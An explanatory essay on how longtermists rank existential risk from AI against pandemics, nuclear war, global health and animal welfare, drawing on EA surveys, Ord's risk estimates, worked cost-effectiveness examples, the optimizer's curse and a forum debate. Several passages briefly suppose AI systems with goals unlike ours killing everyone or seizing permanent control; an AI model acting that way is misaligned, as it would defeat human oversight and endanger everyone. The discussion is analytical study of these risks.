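# How longtermists rank their priorities: existential risk from AI against other causes

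## What longtermists rank, and who does the ranking

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. People who accept it still have to choose what to work on or fund. A graduate might do technical research to make AI systems safe, help detect and contain pandemics, work to reduce the danger of nuclear war, or advise governments on how to regulate the companies that build advanced AI. A donor could fund any of this work or choose something less obvious. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, also mention more stable institutions, better moral values and faster economic growth as ways to shape the far future. Because the graduate can take only one job at a time and the donor can spend each dollar only once, both need a way to rank the options.

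Each of these broad problems is a cause area, meaning a problem that donors and workers can choose to address. Several are existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent loss short of it. Extinction risk is a narrower term that covers only the cases in which every human dies. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it left billions of people alive. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would count only if the survivors never recovered. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could lead to either kind of existential catastrophe, since systems with goals unlike ours might kill everyone or take permanent control and leave people alive.

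Much of the explicit ranking happens within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. The news agency AFP traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007, two financial professionals started GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members give at least 10% of their income, at first to fight global poverty. Longtermism became central later, and the older causes remain. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists bednets, cheaper housing, lead-free paint and the testing of sewage for new diseases among the things effective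 altruists have funded, all chosen for being "important, neglected, and tractable". An effective altruist need not be a longtermist, which makes it harder to infer longtermists' priorities from surveys of the movement.

According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who are among the movement's biggest donors, have given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025. Roughly $21 billion more remains in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation. The largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health, though they are increasing their AI grants.

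Graduates now feel a strong pull towards AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a blog post from September 2026, lists seed grants of up to $20 million for new AI safety organisations and a new institute that wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January. 80,000 Hours (2026), which gives career advice, published an article in November under the line "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". Small donors are in a more awkward position. According to the same blog post, billionaires already cover most of the obvious needs in AI safety, which leaves small donors mainly with partisan groups and political candidates that cannot take certain kinds of institutional money.

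### Neutrality, uncertainty and spreading effort

Cause neutrality is willingness to support whichever cause does the most good. The term describes how someone chooses, whatever cause they end up with. A donor who compares the causes carefully and then gives everything to AI safety is cause neutral, but one who gives a fifth to each of five causes because leaving one out would feel unfair is not. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk asked what lies at the core of the movement, and MacAskill answered that it is the question of how to do the most good with one's time or money. He treated the choice of causes as a separate question and admitted he was uncertain about it.

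Many cause-neutral people have little uncertainty about which cause is best, and uncertainty alone is no reason to split a gift. Suppose a donor with $10,000 thinks there is a 60% chance that AI safety is the better use of the money and a 40% chance that biosecurity is, with the same amount of good at stake either way. The gift is too small to change what the next dollar achieves in either field, so giving it all to AI safety does the most good in expectation, meaning on average across the possibilities, weighted by their probability.

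A large foundation may have reason to fund several causes even if it is quite certain that AI matters most. Funders tend to take up a field's best projects first, so each further dollar does less, and the remaining AI projects may become weak enough that pandemic work is a better use of the money. Workers also have reasons to depart from a general ranking. An experienced virologist may do more good in biosecurity than as a beginner in machine learning, even if AI is the bigger problem.

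Debates within the movement often confuse these ideas. Critics may accuse an organisation that works only on AI of abandoning cause neutrality, when its staff may simply have concluded that AI is the top priority. Cause neutrality depends on whether they would change their priorities in response to new evidence. Managers of a mixed portfolio can lack it too, if they would keep each cause's share fixed whatever they learned.

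### Why longtermists came to stress existential risk

The emphasis on existential risk rests on an argument about scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in 2003 and 2013, and Ord in 2020; Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended longtermism more generally in 2019. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the shared reasoning is that humanity could last for millions of years or longer, so nearly everyone our choices might affect lives in the far future, and even a tiny effect on that future outweighs any effect on the present. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation which settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each, or 10⁵² if those lives were simulated on computers. He argued that if the larger figure has a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth as much as 10²⁰ lives. (His inputs multiply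 out to more than that.) Safeguarding humanity's survival therefore looked like the most obvious way to affect so large a future.

This reasoning assumes that the value of a world is the sum of what each life in it contributes. Tarsney and Thomas give a simple case in which the assumption matters. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. Total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, favours creating the new people if there are enough of them. Average utilitarianism always favours helping the existing people, because that raises the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 keeps it below 1.5. Tarsney and Thomas also show that the two views disagree less when there is a large enough population that the choice does not affect, such as all the humans and animals of the past.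 Averaging views then rank outcomes much as an additive view would, and they give more weight to preventing existential catastrophe than they first appear to.

Longtermists have to rank existential risks against one another by how likely each catastrophe is and how much an extra dollar or worker would reduce the risk. Scale alone cannot settle the order, because if AI and an engineered pandemic could each end humanity, the same future is at stake in both.

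### What effective altruists put first

The fullest evidence on how people in the effective altruism movement rank causes comes from the EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 results from roughly 1,850 respondents. About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% did the same for global health and poverty, though AI risks received the highest rating slightly more often. Biosecurity followed at 62%. Animal welfare had a slightly lower average rating than biosecurity but a comparatively large share of top ratings. Respondents were divided on climate change, with over a third placing it near the top and a similar share saying it should get little or nothing.

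Respondents to the EA Survey rate each cause separately, so they may give several causes the same rating. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss (2024) report that the 2022 round asked for "a rough indication" of how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause, on a five-point scale from no resources at all to "the top priority". A separate question in 2024 asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad categories. Ballan reports that, on average, they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term work for humans, 24.3% to near-term work for animals and 10.0% to everything else. These averages add up to about 106%, so they are only approximate, but the share for longtermist causes, which include AI, is well under half.

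The order has changed a good deal since 2015, when global health and poverty led clearly. Ratings for most causes rose until about 2020. Climate change, mental health and nuclear security have since fallen back, while AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them. Some of these changes may reflect who answers the survey. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022, over a thousand more than in 2024, and nobody knows the make-up of the movement well enough to correct for the difference.

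The 2024 round is the latest listed in EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey*, an index of the published results. The call for responses went out in December 2024, and the findings on causes came out a year later. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes how warnings about AI drew public attention to the movement. The survey answers predate those warnings, so support for AI work may well be higher now.

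The clearest figures on how priorities differ with engagement come from the 2022 round, for which Elsey and Moss looked at which causes each respondent rated highest. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a "neartermist" one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. Respondents judged their own engagement. The longtermist group contained five items (AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk, other existential risks and other longtermist work) and the neartermist group three (global poverty, mental health and other neartermist work), so longtermist causes had more chances to be rated highest. That may inflate the longtermist share at both levels of engagement, but it does not obviously explain the difference between them. Rethink Priorities had found in 2020 that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement,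 and in 2024 engagement was again the strongest predictor of priorities.

A survey that compares different people at one moment cannot establish that people come round to longtermism as they get more involved. People who already worry about AI find more jobs, grants and events in the movement than people who care about malaria do, so they have more reason to become engaged. People who care most about global health may drift away, or build careers in ordinary development organisations and never think of themselves as highly engaged. One commenter on Elsey and Moss's post made this last point, and added that organisers had historically not invited advocates of global health to the movement's Leaders Forum. Moss replied that the pattern also appears with other measures of involvement. For example, respondents who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned more towards longtermist causes.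 His reply weakens the idea that the gap merely reflects how people understand the word "engagement", but it doesn't settle whether involvement changed their views.

Age, gender and ethnicity don't explain the gap away either, since engagement still predicted priorities when Elsey and Moss controlled for them. Temperament might explain it, because highly engaged respondents may have differed in their attitudes to risk before they became involved. They were more comfortable with long shots and with the risk of achieving nothing, and people with those attitudes tended to favour AI work.

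There is some evidence that individuals do change their priorities. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 42% of respondents had switched their main cause since joining. Of those who switched, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. This fits the idea that involvement persuades people, but the data rely on memory and omit everyone who changed their mind and left effective altruism. Rethink Charity cautioned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and priorities. The gap between more and less engaged people is itself disputed. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a separate study, one of its researchers said that almost everyone in the sample was highly engaged and that the results did not support the claim that such people favour longtermist causes.

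All these figures describe effective altruists, only some of whom are longtermists. In Elsey and Moss's 2022 survey, 46% of respondents agreed that the most important part of doing good is how our actions affect the very distant future, and 37% disagreed. Those who agreed more strongly tended to rate longtermist causes higher, with a correlation of about 0.46. That is substantial for this kind of survey data, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Many people support work on AI or pandemics because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes.

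Longtermists and their critics hold four competing positions. Some longtermists rank AI far above every other risk and would devote nearly all new money and people to it. Others agree that the danger from AI is grave but would still spread effort across pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. A third group doubts that survival should get most of the attention and would put more work into making the future good if humanity survives. A fourth group distrusts calculations about the distant future altogether, or thinks they prove much less than longtermists suppose, and favours causes such as global health and animal welfare.

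## How a back-of-the-envelope comparison of causes works

People who rank causes usually rely on a rough multiplication, even if they never write it down. A back-of-the-envelope calculation multiplies a few guessed quantities to compare the good done per dollar or per worker. For work that makes a catastrophe less likely, the formula is:

> good per dollar = probability of the catastrophe × relative reduction bought × value of the future saved ÷ cost

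Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a 2% chance of a flood that would kill everyone in it, and a $1 million levee would halve that chance. The levee saves 2% × 50% × 10,000 = 100 lives in expectation, at $10,000 a life. Longtermists do the same calculation for humanity, and they count the people who would have lived later as well as those alive today.

The probability means little without a stated period, such as a year or a century. The relative reduction is the share of the risk that the money removes, compared with what would have happened otherwise, so paying for a project that someone else would have funded removes nothing. It is easy to confuse with a fall in percentage points, but a relative reduction of a tenth lowers a 10% risk by one percentage point and a 1% risk by only a tenth of a point.

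Effective altruists more often split the same calculation into a cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, which here is the probability of the catastrophe times the value of the future. Tractability is the share of the problem that a 1% increase in the field's resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources, which is higher in a small field. Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar.

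Suppose a field spends $1 billion and each extra 1% of spending would remove 0.01% of the risk. A gift of $100 million raises spending by 10%, so it removes 0.1% of the risk. If the field spent only $500 million, the same gift would raise spending by 20% and remove 0.2%, ignoring diminishing returns. A donor who has directly estimated what the next $100 million would achieve has therefore already accounted for neglectedness, and giving the cause extra credit for being neglected would count it twice.

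### When the size of the future drops out

If an engineered pandemic and an AI catastrophe would destroy the same future, the value of that future appears in both calculations and cancels when we divide one by the other. The comparison then depends only on the probability of each catastrophe, the fraction of that probability we could remove, and the cost of doing so. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives should rank the two risks in the same order as someone who expects humanity to last a few more centuries, provided they agree about everything else.

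The value of the future cancels out of the comparison only if both catastrophes would destroy the same share of it. The survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, in which case preventing the war would save less than the whole future. AI systems that took control might build a civilisation with some value. If it were worth a fifth of what humanity would have achieved, preventing the takeover would save four-fifths of the future's value, and the estimate for AI should fall by a fifth.

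People usually compare AI safety with malaria nets by counting the future's value on the AI side but only the lives saved now on the malaria side, so a guess about how many people might live in a million years can decide the result.

### A worked example with Ord's figures

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known set of probabilities for these calculations. They are his personal estimates of the chance that each source of risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The largest, and some smaller ones for comparison, were:

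| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals unlike ours | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

These estimates date from 2020, and Ord has since revised his view of the dangers. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), for example, he judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the 2020 figures were meant "to show the right order of magnitude" rather than to be precise.

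Suppose that $100 million would remove 0.1% of the risk from AI or 0.5% of the risk from engineered pandemics. Both reductions are invented for illustration. The AI project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10% × 0.1% = 0.010 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The pandemic project lowers it by 3.3% × 0.5%, which is about 0.017 percentage points, or 1 in 6,000. The pandemic project therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe about 1.7 times as much, even though Ord put the risk from AI three times as high.

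On these probabilities, the pandemic project ranks above the AI project if the share of pandemic risk it removes is more than three times the share of AI risk that the AI project removes. A nuclear war project would find it much harder to move up the ranking, because $100 million would have to remove about 17% of the risk from nuclear war to match the pandemic project.

The example treats the two risks as separate, but they are connected. One connection is that a world saved from a pandemic still faces a 10% risk from AI, while a world saved from AI faces only a 3.3% risk from pandemics, so the future saved by the pandemic project is worth slightly less. Allowing for this reduces the pandemic project's advantage from a factor of 1.67 to about 1.55.

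AI may also make other catastrophes more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that this could happen even without AGI. For instance, an AI arms race could make war between states more likely or lead them to cut corners on safety. They describe how such effects might arise but don't estimate their size. Even a modest effect would change the example. If the AI project also removed 0.2% of the risk from engineered pandemics, perhaps by stopping AI systems from helping people design viruses, it would gain another 0.007 percentage points, enough to close the gap.

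### How uncertain the ranking is

The cost of each project is fixed at $100 million and the value of the future cancels out, which leaves four numbers that nobody knows well: two probabilities and two relative reductions. Suppose we are 90% confident that each estimate is within a factor of ten of the true value. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, the usual choice when an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

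Independent errors partly offset one another, so four of them together spread only twice as widely as one on a logarithmic scale (the square root of four). The ratio between the projects is therefore uncertain by a factor of 10², or 100, in either direction. The pandemic project could plausibly be anywhere from a sixtieth as good as the AI project to about 170 times as good. Its estimated lead of 1.67 times is small compared with that range, so the probability that it is really the better project is only about 57%.

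We would need to see a lead by a factor of about 36 to be 90% confident that the apparent winner was ahead. Even if each input were uncertain by a factor of three instead of ten, the chance that the pandemic project was better would rise only to 65%.

The lognormal assumption is itself too simple. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%, which is only ten times Ord's estimate for AI. A lognormal quantity also can't be negative, but some work on AI may increase the risk. Campaigners who want to pause AI development and safety-minded companies that build the most advanced models can hardly both be right about what reduces it.

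The result also depends on whether each input is an average or a midpoint, with the truth equally likely to lie above or below it. The average of a lognormal quantity exceeds its midpoint because the high possibilities lie much further away than the low ones. If the figures in the example are midpoints, each project's average gain is about seven times the gain stated above, so the ranking stays the same. But suppose we understood pandemics better, and those two inputs were uncertain only by a factor of three. The average gain would then be about 0.026 percentage points for the pandemic project and about 0.071 for the AI project, so AI would rank first only because we knew less about it.

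### A calculation from 2026

In 2026 a longtermist blogger published a calculation of this kind in a guide to choosing between causes. The blogger started from an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people with good lives could exist in the future, then cautiously cut this to 10⁴⁰, which amounts to giving the larger estimate one chance in 10¹⁸ of being right. The blogger also assumed that $10 billion would reduce existential risk by 0.01%, reasoning that it could pay for 10,000 people when only about 1,000 were working on the danger that AI might kill everyone. On these assumptions, each dollar lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred trillion (10⁻¹⁴), and multiplying that by 10⁴⁰ gives 10²⁶ extra people in expectation.

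The blogger assumed that global health charities can save a life for $4,500, giving the person another 40 years, and that animal charities spare hens about ten years in cages per dollar. Even if the figure for hens was ten times too optimistic, a dollar could either spare a hen a year in a cage or give a person about three more days of life, and the blogger thought it obvious that the hen should come first. The result depends heavily on how we compare species. One reader calculated that if an animal's capacity for welfare rises with the square of its number of neurons, leading global health charities do 135 times as much good per dollar as campaigns to free hens from cages.

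The final ranking for donors put longtermist political donations first, followed by growing the effective altruism movement, other longtermist donations, animal welfare and global health. The calculation supports only the gap between longtermist work and the last two causes. The order of the top three was a guess, as the blogger more or less acknowledged.

Another reader used the same cost and the same 0.01% but reached a very different result by assuming that the money reduces the risk for only one year. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and if it is 0.1%, about 1,000. In both cases, removing the whole risk for one year therefore adds one expected year of civilisation (1% of 100 years or 0.1% of 1,000 years).

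The reader measured the cost in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A year of civilisation with 10 billion people is worth about 10 billion DALYs averted, so spending $10 billion to gain 0.01% of that year costs about $10,000 per DALY. The blogger's figures for global health come to about $110 per DALY. On the reader's version, global health does about ninety times as much good per dollar.

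Most of the disagreement is about how long the extra safety lasts, but the reader also interpreted the 0.01% differently. The $10,000 per DALY figure is right if the money removes 0.01% of one year's risk. The blogger's chance of one in a hundred trillion per dollar requires a fall of 0.01 percentage points, which is a much larger share of the risk when the risk is low. If the annual risk is 0.1%, that fall removes a tenth of it, and the cost drops to about $10 per DALY. Longtermist work would then beat global health even if its benefits lasted only a year. The ranking can therefore depend on whether the percentage is relative or absolute, though a donor would still have to ask whether $10 billion could remove a tenth of the risk.

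Another reader pointed out that the blogger had also counted the long-run effects of longtermist work but only the immediate effects of health charities. Saving lives in poor countries presumably affects humanity's long-term prospects too, for better or worse. Suppose that a dollar spent on health raises humanity's chance of survival by a millionth as much as a dollar spent on longtermist work. With 10⁴⁰ future lives at stake, the health dollar still adds 10²⁰ people, far more than the 1/4,500 of a life it saves directly. The value of the future therefore cancels here too, once we count it on both sides. Longtermist work still does a million times as much good in this example, but that ratio comes entirely from a guess about how much each kind of work affects survival. The blogger replied that there was no perfect method and people had to use their best judgement.

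### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A donor who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated. It probably came first partly because it is good and partly because the errors favoured it. *Optimizer's curse* gives an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, the decision analysts who named this problem in 2006. Three projects all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error. The error's standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is one unit. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 units.

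The bias shrinks as the projects' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) fixed a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At three units apart, the analyst picks the best project 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

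*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that choosing the top-ranked option may be sound even when its value is overestimated, and that the mistake is believing the estimate. A reader of the post compared this to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs and may lose money on the job.

The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this worry about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people, because we know far more about the short-term benefits of cash. Suppose a funder considers fifteen well-studied projects and fifteen speculative ones. The true effects of both kinds vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million, while the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation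 of 50 lives for the well-studied projects and 200 for the speculative ones. On average, the speculative project with the highest estimate appears to save 388 lives but actually saves 78, while the well-studied project with the highest estimate appears to save 194 and saves 155. A funder who trusts the raw estimates will nearly always choose the speculative project and will usually be wrong.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior, the value expected of such projects before seeing the estimate, and to move each estimate part of the way towards it. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the correct weight on the estimate is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. The well-studied projects get a weight of 100² ÷ (100² + 50²) = 0.8, and the speculative ones 100² ÷ (100²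 + 200²) = 0.2. Since the prior here is zero, a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a well-studied one's to rank equally.

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, defends the same correction using restaurant reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky found a formula that adjusts for the number of reviews in this way on BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking website. It in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. Under that formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score about 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews about 4.70.

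Karnofsky applied the idea to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens unimaginable harm unless you hand over a few dollars. However small the probability, a large enough harm seems to justify paying. But suppose your prior for an action's value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and someone tells you the action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim ends up worth less. Karnofsky also warned against ad hoc discounts, such as assuming a calculation has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, because they may be far too small. The blogger's division by 10¹⁸ in 2026 was such a discount, and it still left 10⁴⁰ future people in the calculation.

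Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but that a bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like the mugging, even on a logarithmic scale. His objection matters a great deal for longtermism because a bell-curve prior makes extreme values almost impossible from the start, whereas one with fatter tails allows that a few actions might matter vastly more than the rest. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and now runs the AI company Anthropic, commented that maximising expected value may be the right goal in principle. He added that explicit calculations are usually a poor way to pursue it because the quantities are too hard to estimate.

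Karnofsky's formula is too harsh if we apply it to the size of the future, because it discounts an estimate more heavily when the claimed payoff is larger. We have ordinary physical evidence that the future could be very long, such as the fact that stars burn for billions of years. We have much less evidence that a particular project reduces existential risk by a particular amount, so the case for discounting is strongest for estimates of that effect.

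The harder problem is finding the prior. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, notes that Smith and Winkler's method removes the bias, but raises the question of where the probability distributions come from. Charity evaluators can at least look at trials of similar programmes. Even so, their results can depend heavily on the prior, as David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's post, showed. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it came from the most cost-effective 5% of charities in that field. If the middle 95% of charities are spread over a factor of 10,000, a typical one needs about $4,500 to save a life. If the spread is only a factor of ten, it needs about $260. Longtermists have no record of averted existential catastrophes from which to estimate a spread.

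A rough correction to the worked example is still possible. Suppose errors in the AI and pandemic estimates spread twice as widely, on a logarithmic scale, as the true differences between projects. Each estimate then keeps a fifth of its distance from the prior, and the pandemic project's lead falls from 1.67 to about 1.1. The order stays the same because both estimates are equally noisy. If the AI estimate were noisier, and typical projects achieved much less than either estimate, the AI estimate would shrink more and the pandemic project's lead would grow. Averaging the raw ranges had ranked AI first because its estimate was uncertain, so a donor who skips the correction may rank the two projects in the wrong order.

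### How precise the probabilities need to be

Some people concerned about AI think it hardly matters whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 20%. In one online exchange, a writer argued that precision beyond the order of magnitude is probably irrelevant, because AI is the most important existential risk once its chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse exceeds 1%, a mark no other risk passes. But in 2020 Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3%, which is above that mark. A dollar may also do more good when spent on a smaller risk.

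A reader answered that people also disagree about the order of magnitude, with some putting the risk from AI well above 1% and others closer to 0.1%. People who give the same number may also have different periods in mind, and a 1% chance within ten years is much more alarming than a 1% chance within eighty.

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the probability assigned to an AI catastrophe. If we lower that probability from 10% to 1% and keep everything else fixed, the pandemic project's lead grows from a factor of 1.7 to 17. At 0.1% it is about 170. At 50%, the AI project comes out ahead by a factor of three. The two projects are equal when the risk from AI is about 17%, so two donors who put it at 10% and 20% would choose differently even though they agree on the order of magnitude. Neither would lose much by following the other's advice. If the true risk were 20%, choosing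 the pandemic project would give up about a sixth of the possible gain. Donors who put the risk at 0.1% and 50% could lose far more by following each other's advice.

All these results assume that $100 million removes 0.1% of the risk from AI. A tenfold error in that figure changes the ranking as much as a tenfold error in the probability of catastrophe. The writer who thought precision unimportant accepted that the 0.1% figure mattered, and knew of no attempt to estimate it directly.

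## AI ahead of every other risk, or several risks at once

Some longtermists put AI first because of how much AGI would change, without estimating what a given sum of money would achieve. *Longtermists Should Work on AI* (Campos and Ace, 2022) makes this case on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. It argues that people who care mostly about the far future and want to do as much good as they can should work on AI directly or on something that would improve how it develops. The ideas were Siméon Campos's, and Amber Dawn Ace wrote them up. The post drew about sixty comments, and Campos answered many of his critics.

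Campos and Ace started from the view that AI is the largest existential risk. Ord had put it at three times the risk from engineered pandemics, and Campos thought the real gap was much wider. Both also expected AGI soon. They relied on researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that AI would transform the world within a few decades, and thought even that was arguably too late. In the comments, Campos favoured a date before 2030.

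Another premise is that AI could do as much good as harm. Longtermists want humanity to survive, but they also want more of whatever they value, such as happiness or knowledge. Campos and Ace argue that a friendly AGI would speed up that growth, and that small early changes in a growth rate have huge effects later, as they did in the spread of COVID-19. But an epidemic stops growing when it runs out of people to infect, and a civilisation would presumably stop growing when it ran out of usable matter and energy. Reaching that limit ten years sooner would add only ten years to a future that might last for billions.

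The upside of AGI matters much more if the world would never get near the limit without it. The post *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed* compares extinction with a world that gives up on advanced AI out of fear. People there might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as we do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them. If that future realised only a billionth of what was possible, a utilitarian longtermist would find it hardly better than extinction. This gives longtermists a reason to want AGI eventually, but doesn't justify hurrying.

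Campos and Ace also claim that AI will shape every other cause, so no future is neutral with respect to AI. They describe three ways a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could turn out. It might have goals unlike ours and kill everyone, have goals unlike ours but do no harm, or share our goals and help us achieve them. One commenter, Karl von Wendt, thought the second outcome was impossible, because a small error in an AI's goals would grow like an error in the aim of a rocket that nobody can steer. Another, MathiasKB, suggested that AI might level off near human ability or excel only in a few fields, and so be just one more important technology. Campos replied that even AI of roughly human ability would work far faster than people, and that anyone with more chips could run more copies of it.

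How large the danger and benefit of AI are is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. The arrival date determines how long people have to prepare and how long other dangers have to strike first. The claim that AI will shape every other cause is about leverage, meaning how much of the future someone can change by working on AI instead of on the cause itself. AI could be the largest risk and still be a poor thing to work on today if AGI were a century away or nobody could influence how it turned out.

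### What has changed since 2022

Events have strengthened the claim about timing more than the others. By 2025, even researchers who argued against focusing only on AI wrote that expected arrival dates for advanced AI kept getting earlier and that fewer people doubted it would come. They also wrote that language models had learned to do several things sceptics had thought they couldn't, though the models still failed in surprising ways. Campos's date of 2030 remains untested.

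The evidence on the size of the danger is more mixed. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports that alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals we intend, looks more promising than some people expected. The post gives this as one reason some longtermists now worry less about AI takeover and more about extreme power concentration. Good news about alignment weakens the claim that AI will kill everyone, but it does little to raise the priority of other causes if the people it reassures turn to another danger from AI.

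Campos also expected genetic sequencing to soon make it possible to catch pathogens that spread unnoticed. A reader of *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) complained that such defences had mostly failed to appear. Despite COVID-19, the reader wrote, governments had not adopted active air filtering or routine monitoring of sewage for new pathogens, and public health in the United States had lost money and trust. If that is right, one of Campos's reasons for dismissing pandemics is now weaker.

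The idea that AI will shape every other cause has gained important supporters, including 80,000 Hours, which now puts AI at the centre of its work. Some of them conclude that the effective altruism movement should look beyond traditional AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that helping the transition to a world with AGI go well also requires work on other neglected problems, such as the welfare of AI systems and their power to persuade people.

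### Catastrophes that come before AGI

Tom Shlomi agreed with Campos and Ace that AI will determine most of the future's value, but thought they were too dismissive of other risks. He argued that if a war or pandemic kills everyone before AGI arrives, humanity loses the good outcome that AI safety researchers are working towards. Campos replied that only AI could kill everyone. He argued that killing all people is much harder than killing 99% of them, and that about 1,000 survivors might be enough for humanity to recover.

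A collapse could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt. Gideon Futerman argued that even if hundreds of millions of people survived and could recover, they might not, because a second disaster might strike while they were still weak or their values might change for the worse during a long decline. Campos answered that people are adaptable, that huge stocks of materials would remain, and that our own path to modern technology is unlikely to be the only one. He admitted that he had not thought hard about the question and could change his mind quickly.

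Another commenter, Arepo, showed how to quantify this. If a collapsed civilisation has a 90% chance of eventually recovering and settling space, a tenth of the probability of collapse counts as existential risk. Campos accepted the method and used it to defend his view that 95% of longtermists should work on AI. He argued that if the risk from AI is 10%, pandemics would need more than a 5% chance of causing a collapse this century to justify having more than one longtermist in twenty work on them, because a tenth of 5% is 0.5%, which is a twentieth of the risk from AI. If the chance of recovery were only 50%, however, a 1% chance of collapse would be enough, so Campos's threshold depends heavily on a guess about something that has never happened.

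Shlomi also pointed out that a catastrophe with many survivors would affect whether, when and how people build AGI. A nuclear war might destroy the companies and governments now leading the field, leaving others to build AGI decades later. Campos replied that surviving AGI mattered much more than whether it took another hundred years. That addresses the delay, but not the possibility that different people would build AGI, under different governments and with different attitudes to danger. They might be more careful after a disaster, or so desperate to recover that they took greater risks. Even a longtermist who works only on AI should therefore care about these effects, although it is hard to say whether they would make AGI safer.

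### Scenarios that may be dangerous to write down

Campos challenged his critics to tell a story, with probabilities, in which nuclear war or a bioweapon kills everyone. He expected the product of those probabilities to be very low, whereas he could think of many stories about AI with a 1% to 10% chance of coming true. Futerman objected that this test favours simple dangers over complex ones, such as a series of disasters that each leave societies less able to cope with the next. Campos answered that a single story only sets a minimum for the risk, but that failing to produce even one is a bad sign.

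Ben Stewart gave a different reason for the lack of stories. A detailed account of how a pathogen could kill everyone might be an infohazard, meaning true information that helps someone cause harm. Evan Murphy suggested sharing such accounts privately with a few trusted people. Campos replied that if each of ten readers has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Murphy thought having nowhere to discuss the details would be stifling. Campos preferred to compare overall probabilities, and Stewart agreed that people could estimate the total risk without publishing the scenarios behind it. When Campos asked for such an estimate, one commenter taking part in a forecasting tournament would say only that the chance of extinction from biological causes by 2045 was "substantially higher than 1/10,000".

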